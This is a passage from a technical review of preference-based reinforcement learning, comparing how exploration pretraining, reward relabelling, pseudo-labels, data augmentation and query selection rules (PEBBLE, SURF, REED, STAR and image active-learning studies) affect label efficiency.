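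The paper does not report a version with pretraining but no relabelling. The experiment therefore measures the effect of relabelling only without pretraining, and the effect of pretraining only with relabelling. The missing version would probably do badly, because the 10,000 exploration steps would keep their novelty rewards and the agent would go on learning from them that unfamiliar states are good, whatever the teacher preferred. If so, each technique helps more when combined with the other, since pretraining supplies exploration data to rescore and relabelling makes that data usable. The three curves don't show how much of this joint benefit comes from each technique, so they don't show which one saves more labels.

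Relabelling doesn't directly add behaviour to the candidate pool, so its gain counts as label reuse. But it can change the pool later, because an agent with consistent rewards learns to walk sooner and then supplies clips of walking.

### Adding pretraining to an on-policy method

Lee and colleagues also added pretraining to their main baseline, Preference PPO, which is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Pretraining improved the baseline on Quadruped-walk and Walker-walk. Lee and colleagues did not claim a gain on the third task, Cheetah-run.

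Because Preference PPO is on-policy, it cannot reuse the exploration data after pretraining. Its gain from pretraining must therefore come from better early queries, a better starting policy, or both. PEBBLE can also train on the exploration data once the reward model has relabelled it, so Lee and colleagues argue that PEBBLE should benefit more.

*B-Pref* removed two of the differences between PEBBLE and Preference PPO. Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms pretraining and disagreement sampling, and ran each ten times on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with six kinds of scripted teacher. PEBBLE still did better in most settings, and by the widest margin on the arm tasks. Several differences remained:

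| | PEBBLE | Preference PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration pretraining | 10,000 steps | 32,000 steps |
| Selection rule | disagreement | disagreement |
| Policy learning | off-policy | on-policy |
| Relabelling | whole buffer | none |
| Candidate pool | all stored experience | experience since the buffer was last emptied |

Preference PPO had over three times as many exploration steps, so a shortage of pretraining can't explain the gap. The selection rule can't explain it either, at least not directly. The remaining possible explanations are off-policy learning with relabelling (label reuse), the larger candidate pool (pool coverage), and any general advantage of SAC over PPO, which would appear even with the true reward. Even this more equal comparison therefore mixes label reuse and pool coverage, two of the three sources of savings.

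An experimenter could separate the two uses of old clips, in queries and in policy training, by letting Preference PPO keep them only for queries. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used an on-policy learner of this kind, with entropy pretraining and query pairs that can include clips from before the latest reward update. On Walker-walk with 1,000 scripted labels, their Preference PPO baseline reached a return of 719, while PPO with the true reward reached 931, so a large gap remained despite pretraining and access to older clips. They did not test the baseline with either one removed, so how much each contributed is unknown.

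### Does pretraining work through coverage?

Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of pretraining to coverage. They argue that varied behaviour lets the teacher give more informative answers, which produce a better reward model. This is plausible, but pretraining simultaneously changes the clips available for the first queries, the policy from which task learning starts, and the experience stored for the learner.

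In the Quadruped ablation, the labelling schedule limits how much exploration pretraining can directly affect the labels. The 1,400 labels came from 20 sessions of 70 queries each, and only the first session, or 5% of the labels, drew on exploration data alone. By the second session, the agent had added 20,000 steps of new behaviour to the original 10,000. If the program had sampled segments uniformly from all stored data, exploration data would have supplied a third of the segments in the second session, a fifth in the third, and about 12% over all 20 sessions. The program actually used entropy sampling, which may have favoured either exploration data or newer behaviour. Coverage could explain most of the gain only if the early labels had a disproportionate effect on what the agent did later. This is possible because the first reward model determines which behaviour the agent practises and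 therefore which clips it produces next.

A better starting policy is another possible explanation, but PEBBLE may not preserve that policy for long. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RIME* that PEBBLE keeps only the policy after pretraining and resets the Q-network. The new Q-network then learns from a reward model trained on very few labels, and its poor estimates can undo what the policy has learned. With 30% of labels wrong, they saw performance drop sharply on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk at the switch from pretraining to the learned reward.

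Their remedy, called a warm start, trains the reward model during exploration to predict the novelty reward. The policy, Q-network and reward model then agree with one another when the labels begin, so the program can keep all three. Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start with and without their filter for wrong labels, using five runs per version:

| Method | Walker-walk return, 10% wrong labels | Walker-walk return, 30% wrong labels | Button-press success, 10% wrong labels | Button-press success, 30% wrong labels |
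|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| PEBBLE with warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Label filter, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Label filter with warm start | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The gains on Walker-walk are 72 and 52 points without the filter, which is less than the standard deviation between runs, and 221 and 284 points with it, which is well above. The warm start adds no exploration steps before the first query, so these gains suggest that the state of the networks at the switch matters separately from the first candidate pool. The warm start may still affect coverage later, because an agent whose learned reward starts out as novelty will probably keep exploring until the labels change that reward. This ablation used only teachers that make mistakes, and the effect could be smaller with accurate labels.

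Pretraining might also make the agent's behaviour easier to judge. Lee and colleagues note that an untrained agent's movements are incoherent as well as repetitive, which makes comparisons hard for people. This can't explain their benchmark results, because a perfect scripted teacher compares incoherent clips as accurately as coherent ones. With human teachers, it would be an additional benefit that those results don't measure.

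### Pretraining under two selection rules

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested all four combinations of two selection rules with and without pretraining. They replaced PEBBLE's entropy reward because, they argue, it encourages exploration without producing clearly distinct behaviours. Their agent instead learns a set of skills. It receives a code $z$ that tells it which skill to perform, and its reward during pretraining typically has the form

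$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

The first term rewards states that are typical of skill $z$, according to a learned model $q$. The second rewards rarely visited states, as in PEBBLE. Together they lead the agent to visit many states, with each skill covering a different part of them.

Mu and colleagues removed pretraining by setting the number of pretraining steps to zero and starting from a random policy. They compared two selection rules, disagreement sampling and a skill-based rule that also favoured pairs from skills with different predicted returns. On Quadruped-run, pretraining improved performance substantially under both rules. With pretraining, the skill-based rule did better than disagreement sampling. Mu and colleagues do not discuss how the two rules compared without pretraining, so it is unclear from their account whether a richer pool made selection more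 valuable.

The result is good evidence that pretraining helps under each of these rules, but it doesn't prove that coverage is the reason. The scripted teacher answered at random when the returns of the trajectories behind two segments differed by less than 30% of the agent's recent average return. More distinct behaviour therefore increased the share of correct labels as well as the variety of queries. Pretraining also gave the agent a set of skills, and the agent began each episode with the one that had the highest predicted return. This better starting policy could help even if the queries stayed the same.

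The exact method of producing variety seems to matter less. Mu and colleagues tried three ways of learning skills on the same task, and all three performed similarly.

### Pretraining on random behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to benefit from random actions, which suggests that an unlabelled first phase does more than improve coverage. Their method, SDP, takes 50,000 steps from a random policy, assumes that all of them are bad, and gives each the lowest reward the task allows. It trains the reward model to predict those rewards and puts the steps in the replay buffer. The agent then practises briefly, and only this newer behaviour enters the candidate pool.

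Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods, including PEBBLE, and compared each with its original version on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved either final performance or the total return over training in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and was never significantly worse. They also ran a study with 16 people on two tasks in which the agent must swing up a pole and balance it. With 40 or 48 human labels per run, SDP outperformed PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures in each task.

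The original versions had the same 50,000 steps, so SDP's advantage comes from how it uses that behaviour rather than from having more of it. By assuming that random actions are bad, SDP gives the reward model information it would otherwise need labels to learn. SDP also keeps the random clips out of the candidate pool, so the teacher isn't asked about behaviour that SDP already treats as bad. In this case a narrower pool may be better than a broader one.

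Muslimani and Taylor tested the two phases separately on Walker-walk, and each alone did worse than both together. The teacher in that test gave numerical ratings rather than preferences, so the result may not carry over exactly to preference learning. The method also depends on random behaviour being close to the worst possible. This is true when a walker has to learn to stand and move, but it would not be true on a task where random behaviour already earns a moderate reward.

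### Later work mostly keeps pretraining

The follow-ups to PEBBLE described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly change the queries, the exploration during labelling, or the treatment of noisy and tied labels. Such papers can keep pretraining without measuring how much it contributes. Merk and colleagues started with a baseline that already had entropy pretraining and added the other parts of their method one at a time. Driss and colleagues extended entropy pretraining from one policy to a population, with a separate replay buffer for each member.

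Merk and colleagues also give an example of entropy pretraining falling short. Their main task was to teach a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Every preference-based version started with pretraining, but agents often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip. A drone can visit many unfamiliar positions and speeds without completing a loop, so high state entropy doesn't guarantee that the pool contains the behaviour the teacher wants.

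*UBP2* (2026) replaces separate preparation with exploration during learning. Its agent learns a model of the environment and a reward function together, with no previously collected interactions and no pretrained reward or dynamics model. This shows that a separate preparatory phase isn't necessary, but *UBP2* also changes the learning algorithm, so it doesn't measure how much worse PEBBLE would perform without pretraining.

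### An experiment that would separate the effects

Training agents on the true reward and on preferences, each with and without pretraining, would show how much of pretraining's benefit comes from better queries. An agent trained on the true reward needs no queries, so pretraining can help it only through the starting policy and the stored experience. Suppose pretraining raised that agent's return from 800 to 840, and the preference-trained agent's return from 500 to 650. If the starting policy and stored experience add the same 40 points for both agents, about 110 of the 150 points would be due to better queries. That assumption would fail if the true-reward agent were already close to the maximum return, so the experimenter should compare the agents early in training as well as at the end.

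*B-Pref* already contains the pretrained half of this experiment. Lee and colleagues pretrained every agent in their comparison, including those that learned from the true reward.

A more detailed experiment would swap the products of pretraining individually. The experimenter would record one exploration phase and one equally long phase of random actions, then start agents from different combinations:

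| Version | Clips for the first queries | Starting policy | Experience for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | random | untrained | random |
| Better queries only | exploration | untrained | random |
| Better policy only | random | pretrained | random |
| Better experience only | random | untrained | exploration |
| All three | exploration | pretrained | exploration |

Every version should use relabelling, uniform sampling and the same number of labels. The code would need separate replay buffers for queries and for policy training, which PEBBLE normally combines. If better queries alone produced most of the gain, the coverage explanation would be right. Testing all eight combinations would also reveal interactions, such as exploration data that becomes useful only once better queries have produced a good reward model.

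*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a model for the version with better experience only. An agent explores without a reward, the program relabels the recorded data with rewards for a task, and a learner trains on the result. The learner can use all the exploration data and doesn't depend on the final exploration policy.

The experimenter could also test the reward models after the first 70 labels, before any policy has been trained on them. Each model would predict the teacher's choices on the same varied set of unseen pairs. If better coverage explains the label savings, a model trained on exploration clips should predict those choices more accurately than one trained without them. This test would take far less compute than training the agents to completion.

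### The price in environment steps

Pretraining replaces some human effort with extra interaction, but adds little interaction on these benchmarks. In the Quadruped ablation, the last labels arrived after about 390,000 steps, so the 10,000 exploration steps made up less than 3% of the interaction up to that point. Lee and colleagues included the exploration steps in all their learning curves, so PEBBLE's reported speed already accounts for them.

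Other versions need more environment steps. SDP uses 50,000 steps of random data, although existing recorded data would also work. In the method of Driss and colleagues, every policy in the population explores separately, so the number of steps grows with the number of policies.

Longer exploration is also not reliably better. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that pretrain without rewards and then learn from a true task reward, tested pretraining phases of up to 2 million steps. In 9 of 18 experiments, longer pretraining failed to improve later performance or made it worse. These agents did not learn from preferences, so the result is not direct evidence about labels. It suggests, however, that the length of the exploration phase needs tuning, and that a designer can't make up for scarce labels just by exploring longer.

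Exploration on a physical robot risks damage that the number of steps doesn't reflect. Merk and colleagues' drone receives 50 commands per second, so 10,000 steps would take only 200 seconds of flight. But an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states would soon steer the drone into new kinds of crashes. Merk and colleagues trained entirely in simulation before flying the real drone.

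## Adding pseudo-labels and data augmentation

The teacher sees little of the agent's behaviour, however well the agent explores. On Walker-walk with 100 queries, the last labels arrive after about 190,000 steps, and the labelled segments cover at most 12,000 of those steps. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model on the rest of the buffer as well. It adds pseudo-labels and temporal cropping, a form of data augmentation, to PEBBLE, and keeps PEBBLE's exploration pretraining and relabelling.

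### How SURF works

After each labelling session, the reward model trains as follows:

1. The program draws unlabelled pairs of segments at random from the buffer. It draws 100 pairs for every new label if the total budget is below 1,000 queries, and 10 pairs otherwise.
2. For each unlabelled pair, the reward model predicts which segment the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label. The program ignores the other pairs.
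3. The program randomly crops the segments in the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs.
4. The program updates the reward model on both kinds of pair, then returns to step 2 with a new batch. Pseudo-labels therefore change as the model changes.

The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{SURF}} = L(A, B, y) + \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[P > \tau] \, L(A', B', \hat y),$$

averaged over the batch. $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the teacher's label for the pair $A, B$. The pseudo-label for the unlabelled pair $A', B'$ is $\hat y$, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]$ is 1 for confident predictions and 0 for the rest. Park and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1 and used four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one.

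They set the threshold to 0.999 on three tasks (Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah-run) and to 0.99 on the others. Both values are less strict than they sound. A Bradley-Terry probability of 0.99 requires a gap of only 4.6 between the two segments' total predicted rewards. Over 60 steps, that is an average of 0.08 per step on a reward scale from −1 to 1, so a small but consistent difference in predicted reward is enough to produce a pseudo-label.

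Such pseudo-labels help even though the slope of the loss is only 0.01 when the model already gives an answer a probability of 0.99. The optimiser, Adam, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so small slopes can still change the network once the slopes on the teacher's labels have also shrunk. Those shrink as the network fits the labels, which doesn't take long with 100 of them. Cropping can also make the slope larger, because the model makes its prediction on the full pair and then trains on the cropped one. If it gives the same answer a probability of only 0.90 on the cropped pair, the slope is 0.10.

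### When a crop keeps its label

Temporal cropping starts with a pair of 60-step segments. The program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, then cuts a clip of that length from each segment, starting at a separate random point in each. The clips must be equally long because the Bradley-Terry model compares total rewards. The cropped pair keeps the original label, on the assumption that slightly shifting or trimming the segments wouldn't change a person's preference.

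Suppose walker $A$ earns a true reward of 0.8 on every step and walker $B$ earns 0.6. Over 60 steps the totals are 48 and 36, so the teacher picks $A$. Any crop to 50 steps gives 40 and 30, so the label is still right.

Now suppose $A$ earns a steady 0.5 per step, while $B$ earns 0.45 for the first 50 steps and 1.0 for the last 10. The totals are 30 and 32.5, so the teacher picks $B$. If the program keeps any 50 steps of $A$ but only the first 50 of $B$, the totals become 25 and 22.5, and the label is wrong. The same error occurs for five of the eleven possible starting points of $B$'s crop. Cropping is therefore riskiest when the full segments are close or when a short event decides the comparison, such as an arm finally pressing a button.

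In practice, the errors seem tolerable. When Park and colleagues varied the cropping range on Walker-walk, cropping helped at every setting, though the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest. Multiplying the states by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to the states worsened performance.

### Results with few queries

Park and colleagues tested PEBBLE with pseudo-labels, with cropping, with both and with neither on Walker-walk, using 100 queries and five runs per version. Pseudo-labels alone sped up learning and clearly raised final performance. Cropping improved performance with or without pseudo-labels, and the version with both did best. Tests on two arm tasks, Window Open with 400 queries and Hammer with 10,000, showed the same pattern. As with PEBBLE's ablation, the order of the versions is clearer from the learning curves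 than the size of each contribution.

SURF outperformed PEBBLE on Walker-walk at each of 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, and its advantage was largest at 50 and 100. This makes sense if the reward model's main problem is a shortage of labels, since additional labels gradually solve that problem even without SURF.

The largest reported saving is on the Window Open task. SURF with 400 queries matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 fell far short. According to Park and colleagues, PEBBLE needs about six times as many queries (2,500) for a comparable result. They took that number from the earlier PEBBLE paper, in which Lee and colleagues used entropy sampling by default and ten runs per method, whereas Park and colleagues used disagreement sampling and five runs for SURF. PEBBLE may also have needed fewer than 2,500 queries. The comparison at 400 queries is better evidence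 that SURF helps, but it doesn't measure how many labels SURF saves.

Even that comparison may not be entirely equal. The published settings are 50-step segments for PEBBLE and 60-step segments, before cropping, for SURF. If the teacher compared the uncropped segments, each SURF label covered 20% more behaviour.

Both methods used disagreement sampling throughout, so the study shows only that label reuse improves performance under one selection rule. Testing whether label reuse matters more than selection would also require runs with uniform sampling, with and without SURF's additions.

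### What pseudo-labels can and cannot add

Pseudo-labels let more of the existing pool influence the reward model. In the earlier example, 5% of the pairs in the pool differ in uprightness and the rest differ in speed. With uniform sampling, 100 queries would produce about five uprightness labels. Over the same ten sessions, SURF would draw 10,000 unlabelled pairs, about 500 of which would differ in uprightness. Once the reward model predicts the preference for some of these with high confidence, it can train on upright and stooped walkers that the teacher never compared.

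Pseudo-labelled pairs contain no new information about what the teacher wants. The pseudo-labels are the reward model's own predictions, based on the five real labels, and can help only if those predictions are right. If no pair in the pool differs in uprightness, pseudo-labels can't help with uprightness. In the linear model, each pair changes the reward weights in proportion to $(P - \hat y)\,z$, where $z$ is the difference in features. If the uprightness entry of $z$ is zero for every pair, no number of pseudo-labels will change the weight on uprightness. A neural network might extrapolate to unseen behaviour, but pseudo-labels from the pool don't test whether the extrapolation is right. As with relabelling, pseudo-labels can still improve the pool indirectly, by improving the policy.

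Pseudo-labels can also entrench an early mistake. Suppose the first clips all show falling walkers, and those that lean forward travel furthest before they fall. The reward model may learn to reward leaning. When it later compares a leaning walker with an upright one, it might wrongly assign a probability of 0.995 to the leaning walker being better. Because that exceeds the threshold of 0.99, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and training on it makes the model more confident in the mistake.

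A single answer from the teacher would do much to correct this. Its loss would have a slope of 0.995 in the right direction, compared with 0.005 in the wrong direction for the pseudo-label, so one real label would count as much as 199 such pseudo-labels. But if all three reward models confidently agree on the wrong answer, neither disagreement sampling nor entropy sampling is likely to send this pair to the teacher. The selection rule and the pseudo-labels therefore fail on the same pairs, some of which uniform sampling would select by chance.

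Researchers in image classification call this problem confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that a simple version of pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels. Blending training examples together and guaranteeing a minimum number of real labels in every batch reduced the problem. SURF's fixed ratio of labelled to unlabelled pairs works much like that minimum. SURF also recalculates its pseudo-labels at every update, so an error can disappear if the model changes its prediction. The confidence threshold filters out only errors the model is uncertain about, but it does seem to matter, since SURF did worse on Walker-walk with a threshold of 0.95 than with higher values.

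*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias worsens as labels become scarcer, and that its severity depends heavily on the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels are therefore riskiest when labels are scarce, which is also when SURF reported its largest gains.

### Learning from unlabelled behaviour in other ways

A pseudo-label reduces the predicted rewards of two segments to a single preference. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) argue in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* that this discards useful information. They train the reward model directly on unlabelled trajectories, using two additional losses.

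One loss uses the number of actions between states, so it doesn't require guessing what the teacher wants. The program picks two states from a recent trajectory and counts the actions between them. It then trains the reward model's internal representation to place states close together when few actions separate them and far apart when many do.

The other loss relies on a guess that the teacher would prefer any trajectory the agent has not yet asked about. It moves that trajectory's predicted rewards towards those of a labelled winner and away from those of a labelled loser. SDP, Muslimani and Taylor's method, relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that random behaviour is bad. Verma and colleagues' assumption is clearly false for a walker that keeps falling, but becomes more reasonable as the policy improves.

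On Quadruped-walk with a budget of 1,000 queries, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the combined method reached about 980, matching an agent trained on the true reward. Each loss alone outperformed PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The combined method also came close to 100% success on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries. The experiments covered only these two tasks, and the comparison with SURF relies on SURF's published curves.

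Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, had the reward model learn how the environment works. Their method, REED, encodes a state and an action as a list of numbers. Before each round of queries, it trains the network on every transition in the buffer to predict the encoding of the next state. A final linear layer, trained on the teacher's labels, turns the state-action encoding into a reward. Actions with similar consequences should have similar encodings, so a label about one also helps the model estimate the rewards of the others.

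REED has two versions. The contrastive version trains the network to distinguish the true next state from other states. The distillation version only trains it to make the predicted and actual encodings match, which it can do by encoding every state identically. The network often did this on the robot-arm tasks, which made it useless.

Metcalf and colleagues also reran PEBBLE and SURF, with ten runs per method, disagreement sampling and a perfect scripted teacher. The scores below are returns averaged over the course of training, as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true reward:

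| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Button-press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
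| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sweep-into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

SURF scored higher than PEBBLE in nine of the ten settings, although several gaps are small compared with the standard deviations, which are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The exception is Cheetah-run with 500 labels, where SURF did much worse than PEBBLE and no better than it did with 50 labels.

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED needs only 50 labels to match existing methods with 500 on the three locomotion tasks. Their averages only roughly support this. With 50 labels, the distillation version of REED scored 0.66 on Walker-walk, 0.65 on Quadruped-walk and 0.63 on Cheetah-run. PEBBLE with 500 labels scored 0.74, 0.56 and 0.86.

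REED's results also suggest that label reuse depends on pool coverage. The contrastive version improved on PEBBLE by about 0.25 on average in the locomotion settings, but by only 0.09 in the arm settings. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to the buffer, because the arm's observations are very similar and there is less to learn from predicting them. Gains were also smaller with an on-policy learner, which improved slowly and so produced less varied data. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the buffer's diversity while keeping the task and learner the same.

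Additional training tasks vary in how much they help. On Walker-walk with image observations, one based on altered images raised PEBBLE's score about fourfold with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50.

### Making the reward model less confident

Whereas pseudo-labels make a reward model more confident, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, try to limit its confidence. With few labels, they argue, the standard loss rewards the model for making the gap between winners and losers ever larger, so it overfits. STAR therefore replaces a label of 1 with $1 - \varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The loss is then smallest when the gap in total reward is

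$$\log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gap is 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. STAR would therefore stop widening the gap at the point where SURF, with its usual threshold, would start adding pseudo-labels.

STAR's second component addresses overestimated Q-values. It trains a conservative Q-function using only states and actions that are actually in the buffer, and keeps the policy close to the actions this function favours. Bai and colleagues tested both components with exploration pretraining and uncertainty sampling in place:

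| Task | Neither | Smoothed labels only | Conservative policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run (return) | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open (success) | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

The conservative policy helped slightly more than the smoothed labels on every task. It improves how the agent learns from a given reward model rather than the reward model itself, which makes label savings harder to explain. Methods that appear to need fewer labels may partly be compensating for weaknesses in the reinforcement learning algorithm. Tasks with fewer labels benefited from more smoothing, which supports the argument about overfitting.

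In these experiments, SURF averaged 43% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward over six tasks, below PEBBLE's 53%. On Cheetah-run, SURF's value estimates were 32% too high, compared with 7% for STAR. Overconfident rewards could explain both this overestimation and SURF's poor score on the same task in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, but neither study tested SURF without its pseudo-labels. The two studies used different budgets and their results differ on whether SURF usually beats PEBBLE, so its advantage is less certain than the original results suggest.

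### Tests on a fixed pool of images

Image classification allows a cleaner comparison between selection and label reuse. The researcher starts with a fixed collection of unlabelled images, chooses some for labelling and trains a classifier. The collection stays the same whatever the classifier learns, so differences in pool coverage can't affect the result. Semi-supervised training, which also uses the unlabelled images, is the counterpart of label reuse.

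*Rethinking deep active learning* (Siméoni, Budnik and colleagues, 2019) combined several selection rules with two ways of using unlabelled images. The network first learned to group similar images without labels. During training, the program spread the known labels to similar unlabelled images as pseudo-labels, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The results below are percentage accuracies averaged over five repetitions. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 small photographs of ten kinds of object. "All images" means the classifier also trained on the unlabelled images.

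| Dataset and number of labels | Random, labelled images only | Entropy, labelled images only | Random, all images | Entropy, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 500 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 91.4 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, using the unlabelled images raised accuracy by 13 points under random selection, while entropy sampling lowered it slightly. With the unlabelled images, random selection needed only 200 labels to match its accuracy with 500 labels and no unlabelled images. With 5,000 labels, unlabelled images alone added 3.1 points, entropy sampling alone added 2.4, and the two together added 6.3.

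On SVHN, adding unlabelled images raised accuracy by 16 points under random selection but lowered it by 13 under entropy sampling. Entropy sampling may have picked unusual images, and the program may then have spread their labels to images from other classes. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but not enough to explain the gap.

Mittal et al. (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, found a similar pattern. Without augmentation, the best selection rule beat random selection by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. With strong augmentation, accuracy improved greatly under every rule, and all the rules finished within 0.4 points of one another. Semi-supervised training on 5,000 randomly chosen labels nearly matched ordinary training on 20,000 labels chosen by a selection rule. Adding the best selection rule to semi-supervised training gained another 0.7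 points with 20,000 labels, but with up to 2,000 labels, random selection worked best.

They suspected that selection had made the labelled images unrepresentative. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, developed a related explanation, in which small and large budgets call for opposite rules. In one of their examples, 80% of the data is easy and 20% is hard, and the hard part needs ten times as many labels for the same error. If error on the easy part falls as $e^{-m}$, then after $m$ random labels (in arbitrary units) one more label reduces the total error by about

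$$0.8\,e^{-0.8m} \;\text{ on the easy part, and }\; 0.02\,e^{-0.02m} \;\text{ on the hard part.}$$

At $m = 1$, these values are 0.36 and 0.02, so the label should go to the easy part. At $m = 10$, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so it should go to the hard part. The better choice changes at about $m = 4.7$.

TypiClust, Hacohen and colleagues' selection rule for small budgets, groups images into clusters and picks the most typical image from each. Semi-supervised training on ten CIFAR-10 labels chosen this way reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The other selection rules they tested did no better than random. Both parts of TypiClust were necessary, since picking typical images without clustering, or random images from each cluster, did worse. This is the clearest example here of selection making a large difference when labels are also heavily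 reused.

Poor uncertainty estimates don't fully explain why uncertainty sampling fails on small budgets. When Hacohen and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a network trained on every CIFAR-10 label, choosing the most uncertain images worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

Later work mostly supports a smaller role for selection. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, found that augmentation and semi-supervised training narrow the differences between selection rules, and that one coverage-based rule then does no better than random selection. However, *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that semi-supervised models do better with a suitable selection rule than with randomly selected examples. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes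 testing whether a budget counts as small or large, then picking a rule to match.

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared query selection, data augmentation and pretraining on three image datasets, with 20 repetitions. Selection alone improved results by 1–4% over labelling randomly chosen images, while augmentation and pretraining improved them by up to 60%. Some uncertainty-based selection rules still gave a small, statistically significant gain when added to the best combination of the other methods. Part of the 60% may come from existing labels, because one form of pretraining used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

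These results transfer to preference learning only in part. A classifier's errors don't change which images it sees next, whereas an agent will seek out behaviour that its reward model wrongly scores highly. Ten labels can also cover ten image classes, but preferences over behaviour have no natural minimum. Still, the image results suggest that the missing SURF experiment should compare uniform and disagreement sampling, with and without pseudo-labels, at several label budgets, since entropy sampling on CIFAR-10 went from harmful to helpful between 500 and 5,000 labels.

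## Comparing selection rules on the same pool of behaviour

In the image experiments, every selection rule drew from the same set of pictures. Tests with agents can only approximate this. They usually give each agent the same task, exploration pretraining and number of labels, and vary only the rule that picks the queries.

An ideal rule would pick the query with the highest expected value of information, which *PEBBLE* describes as the improvement in the agent after it trains on the updated reward model. Computing this would require predicting everything the agent might do after each possible answer, so designers use the reward model's uncertainty instead. Uncertainty can differ widely from the value of information. For example, three reward models may disagree about which of two falls is better, but an agent that already walks will behave the same way whatever the teacher answers.

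### Early results on Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with random queries, using 700 scripted labels on simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games. They called disagreement sampling a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance on some tasks. They published the results for each task only as learning curves, and in discussing the ablations they don't say which tasks it helped, hurt or didn't affect. The Atari curves average only three runs, which is too few to detect small effects.

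The rule could do harm in two ways. It estimated the variance from three models and kept the top tenth of the candidates, so it probably selected some pairs only because the estimate was noisy. It may also have concentrated the labels on unusual clips. Christiano and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their contractors, who worked at uneven rates and so may have given too many labels to narrow parts of the state space.

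Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to uniform sampling in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They explain that uncertainty estimates from an ensemble did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed reward model updates. This is a general remark about their setting rather than a result for a particular game.

Changing the behaviour available for comparison made a much larger difference in the same study. Ibarz and colleagues argued that random exploration covers the states poorly, so the clips look alike and a person can't convey much by comparing them. They therefore started the agent from recorded human play. Without these demonstrations, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and on Hero extra labels didn't help. On Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without.

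That is a sixfold saving, but better coverage may not account for all of it, because the demonstrations also trained the policy directly and the agent kept learning from them throughout training. They also required human effort, although a single recorded episode was typically enough for a significant improvement. On most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and on Enduro, where the human expert played poorly, they made performance worse.

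### Gains on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah

In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling with 1,400 queries and ten runs per rule. Both kinds of uncertainty sampling beat uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk, but not on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run. Among the robot-arm tasks, the rules differed little on Drawer Close and Window Open, which are fairly simple, but uncertainty sampling generally did better on the other four.

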